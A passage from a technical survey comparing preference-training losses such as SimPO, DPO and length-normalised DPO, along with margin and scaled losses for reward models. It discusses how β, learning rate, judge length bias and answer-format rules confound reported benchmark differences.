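SimPO's loss is −log σ(z − margin), where z is β times the difference between the responses' average log-probabilities per token. With Li's settings, a pair's weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.61 as that difference grows from 0 to 0.5. With β at 2 and a margin of 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.50. At Li's lower β, the loss is almost a straight line, so training keeps widening the difference on pairs that the model already orders well, and SimPO has no reference model to limit this. SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points was the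 only significant difference among the 20 variants, but it may be a poor guide to how SimPO performs as people normally use it.

The result in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is consistent with that reading. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper tuned SimPO over four learning rates, four combinations of β and margin, and two dataset sizes. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for DPO. On grade-school maths, SimPO scored 81.8 and DPO 83.4. This isn't a direct replication of Li's experiment, because the model and the data differ.

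Even tuning β separately may not be enough if the learning rate stays fixed. When *GAW-PO* used SimPO's published learning rate, the model didn't learn, and doubling the rate fixed this. Other papers report that a new loss beats DPO without doing a comparable search for DPO's best settings. Their results can show that a particular recipe works, but not that the new loss's curve is responsible. FocalPO, for example, beat DPO in the chat experiments described earlier but scored 2.7 points lower than DPO in Li's maths test, a difference that was also within the noise.

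### Changes bundled with the loss

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length changes the score fed into the loss but leaves the loss's curve the same. One justification, from Zhou and colleagues, is that the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is the single probability closest to them in total KL divergence. The logarithm of that mean is the response's log-probability divided by its number of tokens.

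This division also changes what β means. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained eight open models with length-normalised DPO, using a β of 5 for seven of them. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 if both responses have 50 tokens, and 0.01 if both have 500. Normalisation therefore penalises departures from the reference model less on long responses than on short ones. Ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, which is why the training code has a separate option for the normalised version. *When Data is the Algorithm* nevertheless describes DPO as inherently length-normalised.

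Comparisons between DPO and SimPO test length normalization together with two other changes, the removal of the reference model and the addition of a margin. Both methods use the logistic loss, so a better result for either one is not evidence for or against cross-entropy, although papers often present these results as a comparison of loss functions.

Recent open recipes have mostly varied these other choices while keeping the logistic curve. *GAW-PO* follows the DPO recipe for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model with published training details. *When Data is the Algorithm* takes its normalised version of DPO from the recipe for Tülu 3, another open model. These recipes show that the logistic loss works well enough in practice, but habit and existing code may also have influenced the choice.

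### What the judges and benchmarks measure

Automated judges tend to favour long answers, and changing the loss or normalisation can change how long a model's answers are. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' first experiment, two-stage ORPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval with length correction (24.1 to 23.4) but lower without it (17.8 to 20.0). Which method appears better therefore depends on which figure is reported, though neither gap is large compared with its standard error.

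A single judged benchmark can also account for most of the difference between two averages. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, SimPO averaged 1 point below DPO over 11 benchmarks, and 70% of that gap came from AlpacaEval, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1. SimPO was slightly ahead on two programming tests.

Benchmarks with exact answers avoid the judge's preferences, but their scores can depend on formatting as much as reasoning. Before preference training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under a strict answer-format rule and 62.9% under a lenient one. The strict rule also contributed to SimPO's high score on the largest model. When Li tested five of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on harder mathematical problems, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54. A loss's large advantage on one benchmark may therefore come from the model learning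 that benchmark's conventions.

The labels limit what these experiments can show about learning from people. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, Li's pairs come from a model's own maths answers, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* labels the response from the larger of two models as preferred. The summarisation data do contain human choices, and there the tuned methods were mostly indistinguishable. In theory, losses differ most when raters disagree or make mistakes, and the clearest experimental gains for a different loss curve came from the earlier tests where researchers deliberately flipped labels. Even if losses perform similarly on consistent, machine-made labels, a different curve may still help on noisier human data.

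Losses can reach similar peak quality and still differ in how easy they are to use. In the summarisation experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the model trained with the logistic loss collapsed after long training, while the one trained with the squared loss didn't. Reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden that difference. Picking the best checkpoint is reasonable if a developer can test quality often and reliably, but a loss that tolerates extra training is safer if they can't.

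### Comparisons of reward models

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes separate reward models trained on about 80,000 comparisons. It compares the plain logistic loss with several alternatives, including focal, hinge and margin losses, none of which did better overall on RewardBench.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used data in which raters recorded both which response they preferred and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 3. With m as the strength, it compared three losses:

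- plain: −log σ(z)
- margin: −log σ(z − m)
- scaled: −m × log σ(z)

The margin loss trains the model toward a larger score difference when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives more weight to comparisons with stronger preferences. A fourth model used regression to predict the raters' numerical helpfulness ratings and was not trained on the comparisons. On RewardBench, the scaled loss did best of the three comparison losses by about a point, and regression did about as well. The best model started from the regression model and was then trained on comparisons with the scaled loss. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so at an accuracy near 92% the standard error is about half a point, and a 1-point lead is weak evidence.

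Neither modified loss recovers the share of people who prefer a response. As shown earlier, scaling moves the prediction towards the side with the stronger preferences. A margin exaggerates the majority even when all preferences are equally strong. If 70% of people choose A and m is 1 for every choice, the margin loss is lowest at z = 1.43, which gives a predicted preference of 0.81 after the sigmoid. A gain from either loss may also come from the extra information about strength, which the plain loss doesn't use. The more recent comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues avoids this problem because both methods used the same graded labels.

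RewardBench accuracy also doesn't measure the sizes of the score differences, which affect the trained language model. The more accurate of two reward models can therefore produce the worse language model if it gives its highest scores to responses it has misjudged. To test for this, researchers need to train a language model against each reward model, tuning β separately for each, and then measure quality with something other than the training reward. Zhu and colleagues' test of smoothed labels was a small step in this direction.
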